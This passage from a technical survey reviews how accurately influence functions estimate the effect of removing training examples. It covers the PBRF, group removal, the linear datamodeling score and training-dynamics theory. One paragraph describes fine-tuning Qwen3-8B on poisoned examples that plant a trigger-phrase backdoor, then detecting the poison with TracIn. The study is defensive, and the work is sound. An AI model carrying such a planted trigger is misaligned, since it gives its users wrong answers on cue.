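Bae and colleagues also used a tenth of MNIST to compare the estimated change in test loss with the change measured in three ways. The table shows how well the influence estimates correlate with each set of measured changes.

| Measured change | Correlation | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
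| Cold start | Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Warm start | Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm start | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF | Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

An appendix table gives the MLP's cold-start Pearson correlation as −0.10 instead of −0.55, and its Spearman correlation with the PBRF as 0.91 instead of 0.99. The network's other figures are identical in the two tables, so these differences are probably transcription errors in one of them. The conclusion is the same with either set of figures.

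If each correlation rests on 20 removals, unrelated lists would give values between about −0.45 and 0.45 in 95% of tests. Most of the correlations with retraining fall in that range. Choosing the examples at random also made this a harder test than the one by Basu and colleagues, who removed the examples with the largest scores. The match with the PBRF is clearly real, but weaker for the order of the examples than for their values. LeNet's Pearson correlation of 0.93 probably reflects a few large effects, since its Spearman correlation is only 0.52, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. LeNet's linearisation and solver errors averaged 0.001 or less, so tiny errors do not guarantee a good ranking.

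The choice of Hessian does not explain the result. Bae and colleagues repeated the test on four MLPs with the full Hessian, which Basu and colleagues had used. The Pearson correlations with the PBRF were still 0.85 to 0.98, and the Spearman correlations were 0.71 to 0.88.

### Width, depth, weight decay and damping

Bae and colleagues varied one setting at a time in an MLP trained on a tenth of MNIST to see what changes the size of each part. Linearisation error fell as the width grew from 16 to 8,192 units, which fits the theory that wide networks respond almost linearly to changes in their parameters. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced every part, in agreement with Basu and colleagues.

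Bae and colleagues found no strong effect of depth between 1 and 15 layers, which conflicts with Basu and colleagues' finding that deeper networks give worse estimates. But Bae and colleagues measured distances between outputs, while Basu and colleagues correlated scores with the effects of retraining. The distances could stay the same while the ranking of examples got worse, so the depth result weakens the earlier claim without refuting it.

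More damping reduced linearisation and solver error, because it keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$ and makes the matrix easier to invert, but it widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased linearisation error.

### Whether the PBRF is the right question

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one users normally assume, and are not inherently fragile. They propose the PBRF as the reference for judging the estimates, and researchers have largely taken up the idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classical reformulation. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) compare their estimates for groups of examples with the PBRF instead of with retraining. Even so, *Provably robust learning of regression neural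 networks using β-divergences* (2026) notes that there is "no universal consensus" on how to interpret influence functions for neural networks.

One objection to the PBRF is that users who ask what a model would have done without a certain document want to know about a model that never saw it. The PBRF instead describes a small adjustment to a model that did see it, with a penalty for changing its other predictions. The difference is greatest for examples that the model has learned perfectly. If the loss on an example has reached its minimum of zero, the gradient of that loss with respect to the prediction is also zero, so the example's PBRF effect is exactly zero. In the two-weight model above, the PBRF shows no effect from removing the second example, although a model trained from scratch without it gets that case completely wrong. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly,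 and the memorised examples may be the ones that a user most wants to find.

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF is "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions". High agreement with it shows that the calculation worked, but not that the result is useful. Each value of the damping $\lambda$ defines a different PBRF. In the four-number model stopped at 5, the estimated move is 75% of the PBRF's move with no damping, 83% with a damping of 0.5 and 99.8% with a damping of 100. At that last value, both moves are about $-0.012$, while removing 10 lowers the fully trained value by 2. Raising the damping can therefore improve the agreement while making the PBRF a less interesting reference.

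Some evidence supports the estimates without relying on the PBRF. Bae and colleagues tried two-stage retraining, which continues training once with the full data and once without the example, then adds the difference in parameters to the original model. It doesn't penalize changes in predictions or parameters. For the MLP on MNIST, the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates rose from 0.21 for an ordinary warm start to 0.73, compared with 0.98 for the PBRF. On three other datasets, it rose to between 0.52 and 0.92. The correlation probably rose because two-stage retraining measures the effect near the original parameters, where the influence function takes the query's gradient. Subtracting a constant shift in loss can't explain the gain, since it leaves correlations unchanged.

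Bae and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that the tasks that motivate influence functions rarely need exact retraining effects. To test this, they gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked the images by self-influence, the effect of removing an image on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and the influence-function ranking also did much better than a random order. This shows that the scores can be useful where they do not predict retraining. But it is weak support for the PBRF in particular, because the only baseline was random choice. Mislabelled images often have a high training loss, so ranking by loss would have been a useful baseline that takes less computation.

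Wei and colleagues offer a better defence of local questions, although they reject the PBRF as the reference. Many people who study a model did not train it. Someone who downloads a model with open weights may not have the training algorithm or the saved checkpoints, and so cannot retrain it from scratch. They cannot measure how much an example contributed to the model, but they can measure how sensitive the finished model is to it. This justifies asking a local question, but it does not show that the answer can replace the effect of retraining.

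### Checking a fast solver against the PBRF

Using the PBRF to compare solvers is less controversial. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining such models to check the scores would have taken far too much compute, so they checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on smaller models.

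They trained MLPs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each of ten random test examples per setting, they computed the influence of 500 random training examples by three methods and correlated the scores with the PBRF. They then ran a similar test on a language model with 810 million parameters, averaging the correlations over five queries.

EK-FAC and LiSSA both agreed with the PBRF better than the gradient dot product, so the curvature matrix is worth including. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster when there were several queries, because LiSSA reruns its recursion for each query, while EK-FAC needs only matrix multiplications after a single fitting step.

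The test has limits, some of which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Minimising the PBRF objective for a large model is a noisy optimisation problem, and they could not be sure of solving it accurately, so the reference for the language model is approximate. That model was also about 64 times smaller than their largest. They report Pearson correlations, which a few extreme values can dominate, and they found that influence scores in language models are heavy-tailed.

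They also concede that they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects they ultimately care about. They expect influence functions to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganisation of the model's internal representations. Their experiment therefore validates EK-FAC as a fast way to compute a known quantity, but leaves open whether the highest-scoring sequences are the ones that caused a model's behaviour.

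### Separating the question from the error

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, generalise the argument of Bae and colleagues. They describe any influence score by three choices: the behaviour to explain, such as the loss on a query; the change to the training data, such as removing an example; and the training process that responds to the change, such as full retraining or one gradient step. Two scores that differ in any of these choices have a "specification mismatch" and can disagree even if both are exact. Approximation error is defined only relative to a reference that makes the same three choices.

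They tested this on logistic regression with weight decay, where the loss is strictly convex and they could compute the reference values accurately. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of examples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ranking examples by their effect on the query's logit, the model's raw score for the class, instead of its loss gave a $\tau$ of 0.408, so about 30% of pairs changed order. Re-optimising after a tiny change in an example's weight ranked the examples almost exactly as removing them did, with a $\tau$ of 0.980. But the rankings from one gradient step and from the inverse-Hessian response had a $\tau$ of only 0.043, close to chance. In this model, influence functions are nearly exact for removal, while the gradient dot product estimates a different quantity.

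Li and colleagues' test on a small convolutional network is harder to interpret. After local re-optimisation, removing an example and giving it more weight produced nearly unrelated rankings, with a $\tau$ of $-0.052$ or $0.060$ depending on the added weight. The signs of the effects matched for only 5% to 11% of the examples, when chance would give about half. Continued training could explain this. If it lowered the query's loss under both interventions, the two effects would have opposite signs after they reversed one to make the interventions comparable. The disagreement might then come from the non-convergence gap rather than from a difference between removing an example and reweighting it.

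The choice of behaviour also matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong and ranked the training images by their estimated harm to 5,000 correctly labelled images. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is about 0.2 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. When the behaviour was the loss, influence functions computed with LiSSA scored 0.535 and the gradient dot product scored 0.401. The inverse Hessian therefore still helps when the baseline is the gradient dot product, which is more demanding than the random order in the earlier mislabelling test. When the behaviour was the logit, LiSSA fell to 0.421, while TracIn rose from 0.349 to 0.602, the best score of any method.

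The same study includes a test that does not require agreement on a reference. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on science questions that included 500 poisoned examples. These taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context, and the attack worked 80.9% of the time. TracIn, with the logit of the answer as the behaviour, found the poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.872. Retraining without the top 10% of its ranking cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%, almost the same as the 5.0% from deleting the poisoned examples directly. The method most similar to influence functions in the experiment was TRAK, which applies a similar formula to compressed gradients. Its best average precision was 0.193, compared with 0.105 for random choice. Li and colleagues did not run LiSSA or EK-FAC on this task,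 so the weak result may come from TRAK's compression rather than from the influence function itself.

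## Tests that remove groups of examples

Removing many examples at once usually changes a model more than removing one, so the effect is easier to distinguish from the randomness of retraining. Basu and colleagues recommended removing groups for large datasets, as did Epifano and colleagues.

Training randomness hides the effect of removing a large group much less than the effect of removing one image. For random halves of CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues found that training randomness caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of half. If the effects of images add up, choosing a random half of the 50,000 images has an effect with 12,500 times the variance of a single image's effect. In a leave-one-out test, training randomness would then cause about 43,000 times as much variance as the choice of image. By this rough calculation, perfect estimates would have a correlation with one round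 of retraining of only 0.005 for leave-one-out tests, compared with 0.48 for random halves.

Larger groups also make the estimation harder, because the formula assumes that the curvature of the training loss stays the same. Removing a quarter of the data can change the curvature a lot.

### Why summed scores fall short

The influence function estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the scores of its members. In the four-number model, removing 3 and 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of $-2.5$. The gradients of the two numbers are 1 and $-6$, so the estimate is $-5$ divided by 4, or $-1.25$. The estimate is half the true change because the formula uses the curvature of all four numbers, but only two remain.

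For every pair of numbers, the estimated effect of removing the pair is exactly half the true effect, so the estimates rank the pairs correctly. They can misrank groups of different sizes. Removing 10 alone has an estimated effect of $-1.5$ on the mean and a true effect of $-2$. The estimated effect is larger in size than the estimate for removing 3 and 10 together, but the true effect is smaller.

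Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence scores on logistic regression with weight decay. For each of five datasets, including hospital records, emails and MNIST, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. To make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, they made most groups coherent, with members that shared a feature value, a cluster or a class, or had the highest or lowest scores for a query. They then retrained the model without each group and measured the changes in the prediction on the query, the loss on the query, and the loss on the removed examples.

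The Spearman correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, but the scores often differed greatly from the effects in size. They consistently underestimated the effects, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on the query. In the four-number model, for example, removing the number 10 lowered the loss on the query 1, and the score overstated the decrease.

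The correlations also held for groups that were not constructed for the test. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the summed scores of each worker's examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of removing those examples. The number of examples a worker wrote, which was as high as 35,000, did not predict their influence.

### When the order can fail

To explain the pattern, Koh and colleagues compared the summed scores with a Newton step on the loss of the remaining examples. This step uses the Hessian without the removed group, so for the numbers 3 and 10 it gives exactly $-2.5$. The Newton step closely matched retraining on most of their datasets, so most of the error in the summed scores came from using a Hessian that still included the removed group.

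Koh and colleagues proved that the summed score underestimates the Newton estimate of the loss on the removed examples, apart from small terms. The summed score can fall short of that estimate by a large factor when the regularisation is weak. There is no such guarantee for a single query, and they constructed groups whose summed influence on a prediction had the opposite sign to the Newton estimate.

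Copies of a single example show how the order can fail even when the signs are right. For a binary classifier such as logistic regression, the Newton estimate of the effect of removing $k$ identical copies on a prediction is

$$\text{Newton estimate}=\frac{\text{summed influence}}{1-kh},$$

where $h$ is the leverage of one copy, the share of the curvature in its own direction that it supplies. In the four-number model each number has a leverage of $\tfrac14$. If ten copies each have a leverage of 0.09, removing them all has ten times the predicted effect. If the leverage is 0.01, the effect is only 1.11 times the predicted one. Two groups with equal summed scores can therefore have very different effects, depending on how many similar examples remain.

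Results on real datasets were much better than this theory guarantees, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. They did not test whether the pattern extends to neural networks.

### Rescaled influence functions

A simple improvement is to calculate the effect of removing each example with the correct curvature, then add up the results. Removing 3 raises the mean by 0.33 and removing 10 lowers it by 2, so the sum is $-1.67$, which is closer to the true $-2.5$ than the ordinary estimate of $-1.25$. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes replacing the ordinary estimate with this sum. For logistic regression, this only requires dividing each example's estimated parameter change by $1-h$, which adds almost no computation.

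The correction is largest when a model has many parameters for each training example. Average leverage is at most the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For a spam dataset with 3,294 features and 4,137 emails, that limit is about 0.8, and an example with a leverage of 0.8 has five times the effect that the ordinary formula predicts. For 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each, the limit is 0.013 and the correction hardly matters.

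Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions with mild weight decay on image, text and audio data, and removed random and structured groups containing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. In essentially every case, the rescaled estimates were close to the retraining results and the ordinary estimates were too small. The two kinds of estimate agreed when there were many more examples than features, or when the weight decay was strong. In another experiment, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data. The ordinary estimates understated the effect of removing this copy, so someone looking for poisoned data could overlook it.

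Rescaling works for groups only if the members do not share directions in parameter space. If two examples depend on separate parameters, removing one does not change the curvature used to estimate the effect of removing the other, so the two separate effects add up exactly to the effect of removing both. The numbers 3 and 10 share the model's only parameter, so the rescaled sum still misses a third of the change. For the ten copies with a leverage of 0.09, rescaling multiplies the estimate by 1.10 when it should multiply it by 10. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the difference between the rescaled sum and the full Newton step that depends on how much the examples overlap and grows with the square of the group size. They expect little overlap in high dimensions, where different examples should point in nearly perpendicular directions.

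Like Koh and colleagues, they tested only logistic regression, although four of their image and audio datasets consisted of features computed by a pretrained network. Retraining did not change that network, so the loss stayed convex.

### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test of attribution methods for neural networks removes random groups. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it as the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It has four steps:

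1. Choose many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, usually half of it.
2. Train models from scratch on each subset and average their outputs on the query.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, and average it over many queries.

The linear datamodeling score is named after datamodels, which are linear functions fitted to predict a model's output from the list of training examples it saw. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets and averaged the correlation over 2,000 queries. They say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough because the average correlation settles quickly. The same models can be reused for every query and attribution method.

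Comparing ranks across subsets of equal size also suits influence functions. Removing two of the four numbers makes every estimate too small by the same factor, so the order does not change. This may be why Park and colleagues could drop the leverage correction, which is the division by $1-h$ in the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression that their method starts from. They found that the division had little effect.

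Five models per subset are not always enough to remove the noise. The table shows the highest correlation that a perfect estimate of the average output could reach, calculated from the noise levels that Vary and colleagues measured. They released the outputs of all the trained models, so others can run the test without retraining.

| Model and data | Subsets | Models per subset | Noise variance divided by signal variance | Highest correlation with five models per subset |
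|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 40 | 3.43 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question answering | 400 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 400 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The number of subsets also matters, because the Spearman correlation in a small sample is biased towards zero. If the true correlation is 0.4, four subsets give about 0.32 on average, and averaging over more queries does not remove this bias. Vary and colleagues correct it with a formula that also uses Kendall's $\tau$. With the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it. They also corrected for training noise as well as averaging over it, and so reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

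### Scores for influence functions

Park and colleagues found that the influence functions available in 2023 did significantly worse on this test than TRAK. More recent versions have done better. Vary and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Averaged over ten models, the scores reached an LDS of 0.464, close to an earlier published result of 0.468. Noise would lower the LDS of a perfect estimate only to 0.96, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from error in the scores, including any error from assuming that the effects of individual examples add up.

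The ranking of methods depends on the model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) introduces a method that uses sampling instead of an inverse Hessian. This method consistently scored higher than EK-FAC for a ResNet-9 trained on small subsets, but lower for Pythia-14M, a small language model. MAGIC's much higher correlation for a ResNet-9 is not comparable, because it was measured for one fixed training run, whereas the LDS averages over seeds.

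### A high score with the wrong top examples

A high LDS does not guarantee that the scores identify the ten training examples that caused a prediction. If the effects add up exactly and there is no noise, the Pearson correlation across random subsets equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects across all the training examples. With tens of thousands of examples, a few important ones have little weight in that correlation.

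Suppose that ten of 50,000 training examples each have an effect of 10 on a query, and the effects of the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A method that gives the ten important examples a score of zero and gets all the others exactly right would have a correlation of 0.99 with the true effects. A method that finds the ten and gives every other example a score of zero would have a correlation of only 0.14, although it would be much more useful to someone debugging the prediction.

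An average of 0.464 over queries can also include some queries with accurate scores and others with nearly useless ones. The two kinds are hard to tell apart with 100 subsets, because a measured correlation of 0.46 for one query has a 95% interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.60.

Some researchers therefore add a test that removes the top-ranked examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes the LDS for GPT-2 from 100 public retraining subsets. It then ranks the training texts by their total influence on 50 validation texts, retrains without the highest-ranked ones, and compares the result with random removal. This tests the top of the ranking more directly, but only for the 50 validation texts together, so a training text that mattered greatly for just one of them might not rank high enough to be removed.

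### Clusters within a group

A summed score can be near zero because no member of the group matters or because large effects cancel. In an October 2026 paper, Choi and colleagues show that the summed estimate is the average, or centroid, of a set of points. Each point is the parameter change that one member would cause if its weight were scaled up to that of the whole group. To measure the spread that the average omits, they use Bregman information, which is the average distance of the points from their centroid. For a single query, this is half the variance of the members' scores. For random groups containing 1% of the training data, the estimates tended to have larger errors when this variance was larger.

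The corrected estimate splits the group into clusters of members with similar effects. It keeps the direction of each cluster's contribution but sets its size after subtracting the curvature that the removed examples supplied. For the numbers 3 and 10, this subtraction halves the curvature, so the estimate doubles from $-1.25$ to the exact $-2.5$. One adjustment is enough there because the model has a single parameter, but in a larger model different parts of a group may need different adjustments.

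Choi and colleagues compared a single adjustment for the whole group with separate adjustments for two clusters. They used 100 random groups and 100 queries for each model. The table gives the median $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions. Unlike a correlation, $R^2$ falls when the predictions have the wrong scale.

| Model and data | Share of data removed | One adjustment | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
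| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| MLP, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Even a single adjustment improved on the summed estimate for all three models. The clusters helped most for logistic regression, where the groups were largest. Clustering with ordinary distances between gradients was almost as accurate as clustering that used the curvature, and for 1% groups on MNIST it took 0.28 seconds instead of 59.4.

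These experiments compared the estimates with the PBRF, so the high $R^2$ values do not show that the estimates predict the results of retraining. The experiments also used random groups, which Koh and colleagues expected to be the easy case because removing a random group changes a model less than removing a coherent group of the same size.

### Examples that matter only together

If a training set contains two copies of a text, removing only one may not change a prediction, even though removing both does. The two leave-one-out effects then sum to zero, so even perfect single-example estimates would miss the joint effect.

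Measuring influence on random subsets of the training data partly solves the problem of duplicates. If an example appears twice, half of the random halves that contain one copy lack the other, and in those the single copy matters. If the model needs at least one copy to answer correctly, each copy has an average influence of one half, and the two add up to the full effect. Park and colleagues compute TRAK scores from models trained on random subsets partly to handle duplicates better.

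The solution fails for larger groups. With ten copies of an example, each copy matters only when the other nine are all missing, which happens in one half-size subset in 512. The ten average influences therefore add up to about 0.02, although removing all ten copies has an effect of 1. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in simple settings, the effect of removing a group can differ from the sum of its members' influences by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

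They also explain why sums often work anyway. They describe a model's output as a function of which examples are in the training set, and split it into a constant, a part for each single example, and parts for pairs and larger combinations. The best linear datamodel captures only the constant and the single-example parts, and its coefficients are the average influences. Its error therefore equals the size of the remaining parts, which must be small if replacing most of a random training set with other examples barely changes the output. The measure of this stability was above 0.9 for about 44% of 1,000 test images, and it was low for images near the decision boundary. However, a nearly constant output also counts as stable, so high stability does not show that the scores can predict which subsets give better outputs.

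The LDS also misses some failures of this kind. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes six subsets of the training data that have the same summed prediction, although four lead to success and two to failure. This happens, for example, if the model needs one item from each of two pairs and all four items have equal scores. Of the six ways to choose two items, four include one from each pair. In the paper's two retraining experiments, a fitted linear datamodel had an LDS of only 0.341 and 0.032, which suggests that interactions can matter a lot, though retraining noise may account for part of the shortfall.

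Correcting the curvature doesn't recover these effects when the model fits every copy perfectly, because the copies' gradients are then zero and their estimated influence stays zero. Retraining without the copies would show that they matter, but only if the researcher already knows which examples to remove together, and a training set of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion possible pairs.

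## Mathematical results on the course of training

An influence function uses only a model's final parameters, so its estimate does not depend on the training steps that produced them. Removing an example, however, changes the first training step that would have used it and every step after that. Several groups have derived how this change affects the rest of training. Their results show when the influence formula matches the result of training without the example, and they have led to attribution methods that follow the training run.

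### Five assumptions, and a theorem without convexity

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examine five assumptions that influence methods make and that neural networks may violate:

1. The loss is convex, so each weight on an example leads to a single set of final parameters.
2. The Hessian has no zero or nearly zero eigenvalues, so inverting it is numerically stable.
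3. The path that training takes does not matter.
4. The effects of separate training steps simply add up. TracIn relies on this.
5. The final parameters respond almost linearly to a small change in an example's weight.

They argue that researchers can work around the first four, but that the fifth limits what any influence method can predict.

Convexity is unnecessary if the Hessian is non-singular, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is zero. Some may be negative. Let $\theta_0$ be the trained parameters and $\epsilon$ the extra weight on example $z$. If the loss is twice continuously differentiable, then for every small enough $\epsilon$ there is exactly one point $\Theta(\epsilon)$ near $\theta_0$ where the reweighted loss has the same gradient that the original loss had at $\theta_0$:

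$$\nabla J(\Theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\Theta(\epsilon))=\nabla J(\theta_0),\qquad \frac{d\Theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_0).$$

The second equation is the usual influence formula. If $\theta_0$ is a strict local minimum, $\Theta(\epsilon)$ is one too for small $\epsilon$.

The theorem also covers unfinished training, because it keeps the gradient constant without requiring that gradient to be zero. In the four-number model stopped at $\theta=5$, the gradient is 1. Removing the number 10 leaves a loss whose gradient is 1 at $\theta=3.33$. The influence estimate of $-1.25$ therefore approximates the move from 5 to 3.33, whereas retraining continues to 2.

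For a Hessian with zero eigenvalues, Schioppa and colleagues hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the rest. In practice they keep only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, which Arnoldi iteration can find. Ordinary weight decay is too weak to make the Hessian safely invertible. In their ResNet, the weight decay was about 0.0001, while the most negative eigenvalue was about $-5$.

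This workaround makes the formula computable, but training does not hold the flat directions fixed, and the theorem does not guarantee that retraining would end at $\Theta(\epsilon)$. Determining whether it would requires following the training steps.

### One parameter, step by step

Suppose that gradient descent uses a learning rate of $\eta_t$ at step $t$. Let $r_t$ be the response, the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change with the extra weight $\epsilon$. Differentiating the update rule gives

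$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),\qquad r_0=0,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at that step. The last term is the example's direct push, and the first carries all earlier pushes forward through the curvature. Schioppa and colleagues prove the same result as a sum over steps and point out that TracIn keeps only the direct pushes. Its total would be the same if the steps came in a different order, which cannot be right in general, since each step starts from where the previous one ended.

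The difference is visible in a model with one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and an example whose gradient is always 1. The recursion is then $r_{t+1}=(1-0.1h)\,r_t-0.1$, where $h$ is the curvature.

| Curvature | Steps | Response | TracIn's sum | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.65 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 50 | −0.99 | −5 | −1 |
| 0 | 10 | −1 | −1 | undefined |
| 0 | 50 | −5 | −5 | undefined |
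| −0.5 | 10 | −1.26 | −1 | +2 |
| −0.5 | 50 | −20.9 | −5 | +2 |

With a curvature of 1, the gradient pulls the parameter back toward the minimum, so the response approaches the formula's value of $-1$, and the formula is wrong only if training stops early. With zero curvature, nothing pulls the parameter back, so the response grows by 0.1 at every step.

With a curvature of $-0.5$, the parameter is at a local maximum of the loss. The example first moves it slightly downhill, and the slope then moves it further at every step. The formula has the wrong sign for training, but it correctly gives the shift of the maximum. Adding weight $\epsilon$ moves the maximum by $+2\epsilon$. This maximum is the stationary point that the theorem without convexity describes, and gradient descent moves away from it.

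In the recursion, the response also depends on when training uses the example. Suppose that training uses it only once in 50 steps. If it is used at the last step, the response is $-0.1$. If it is used at the first step, later training shrinks the response to $-0.0006$ when the curvature is 1 and enlarges it to $-1.09$ when the curvature is $-0.5$. TracIn's sum is $-0.1$ in all three cases.

### How far apart two runs can drift

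Schioppa and colleagues then bound the distance between the parameters $\theta_{0,T}$ of an ordinary run after $T$ steps and the parameters $\theta_{\epsilon,T}$ of a run with the extra weight. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches. The bound assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region, where the extra weight changes the gradient by at most $C\epsilon$, and where the loss at each step and its gradient are both $A$-Lipschitz, which means that they change by at most $A$ times the distance moved. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, then

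$$\lVert\theta_{\epsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert\le C\epsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big).$$

Because of the exponential, the bound can become very large in a long run, but the actual gap may be much smaller. In the one-parameter model with a curvature of 1, $C$ and $A$ are 1 and $S$ is 5 after 50 steps. The bound is then about $110{,}000\,\epsilon$, while the actual gap is $0.99\,\epsilon$. For a run of fixed length, the bound is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the linear approximation holds for a small enough weight. The weight of a real example may not be small enough.

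Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They then resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of the run with 16 training examples up-weighted, keeping the batch order and all other randomness fixed. The distance from the ordinary run grew exponentially with $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, a straight line fitted the logarithm of the distance in the slower phase with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9.

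The fitted slopes ranged from 30 to 130, depending on $\epsilon$. If the parameters responded linearly in $\epsilon$, doubling $\epsilon$ would double the distance at every step and leave the slope unchanged. The different slopes are therefore more direct evidence against the linear assumption than the exponential growth, which a linear response can also show.

### Predictions that fade

Schioppa and colleagues next tested how long influence scores stay accurate. From a fixed checkpoint, they computed scores for 32 training examples on 16 test examples. They then continued training once for each training example, subtracting a hundredth of its loss from the batch loss at every step. They compared the resulting change in each test loss with the corresponding score, recording the Pearson correlation over the 512 pairs after each step. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples.

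For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and oscillated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high, peaking at about 0.3 for TracIn, and it faded more slowly. The correlation for BERT also faded more slowly with plain stochastic gradient descent than with the Adam optimiser. Inverting the Hessian with conjugate gradient, which Koh and Liang used, gave scores with no predictive power at any step. Conjugate gradient assumes that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so Schioppa and colleagues had to switch to conjugate residual, a related solver that does not make this assumption.

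They conclude that influence scores can predict only the result of a limited number of further training steps, so retraining from scratch is the wrong test. The size of the intervention in the experiment may exaggerate how quickly this predictive power fades. It changes the batch loss at every step by a hundredth of one example's loss. If the batch loss is an average, that is about 500 times the weight of one image in the average over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, so the runs may leave the linear range sooner than they would after an ordinary removal.

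The other is that the scores used only the starting checkpoint, so they could fail either because the response stops being linear or because the Hessians and gradients change as training continues. Scores computed with the full recursion would separate these two explanations, but the experiment did not include them.

### Correcting errors in a few steps

If the scores are accurate for a short time, a few training steps on influential examples should change a prediction in the expected direction. Schioppa and colleagues tried this on test examples that the two models got wrong. In one version, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the test example's correct label, and trained on them for up to 50 steps. In the other, they trained on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, with their labels unchanged. The baseline relabelled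 random training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction.

Both versions corrected far more of BERT's errors than the baseline did. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the average success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Training on the opposing examples did not work on this dataset, because only 54% of them had the desired label. With two classes, any example that opposes a wrong answer is likely to belong to the right class, but with ten classes it may belong to any of the other nine.

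The BERT result shows that the scores are useful for repairing a model without retraining it. The result is weaker evidence about which examples caused the error. Training on relabelled sentences that resemble the test sentence would probably also fix the prediction, and the experiment had no baseline that selected examples by similarity.

### When the response settles on the influence formula

Mlodozeniec and colleagues study the same recursion with random batches. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they treat the trained parameters as a draw from a probability distribution and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. Their method trains several models, predicts how the removal would change each model's parameters, and shifts the parameters by that amount. The shifted models are approximate draws from the distribution that retraining without the example would produce.

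They prove that after enough training the response approaches the influence formula, without assuming convexity. The theorem is about stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches, for a run that converges to the set of local minima, which they define as points with zero gradient and no negative curvature. It has six conditions:

1. The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the removed example's loss are Lipschitz continuous and bounded.
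2. The step sizes are positive, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.
3. The parameters and the response both stay bounded during training, with probability 1.
4. At every local minimum, the gradient of the example's loss lies in the span of the Hessian, so it has no component along a flat direction.
5. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the local minima are uniformly bounded away from zero.
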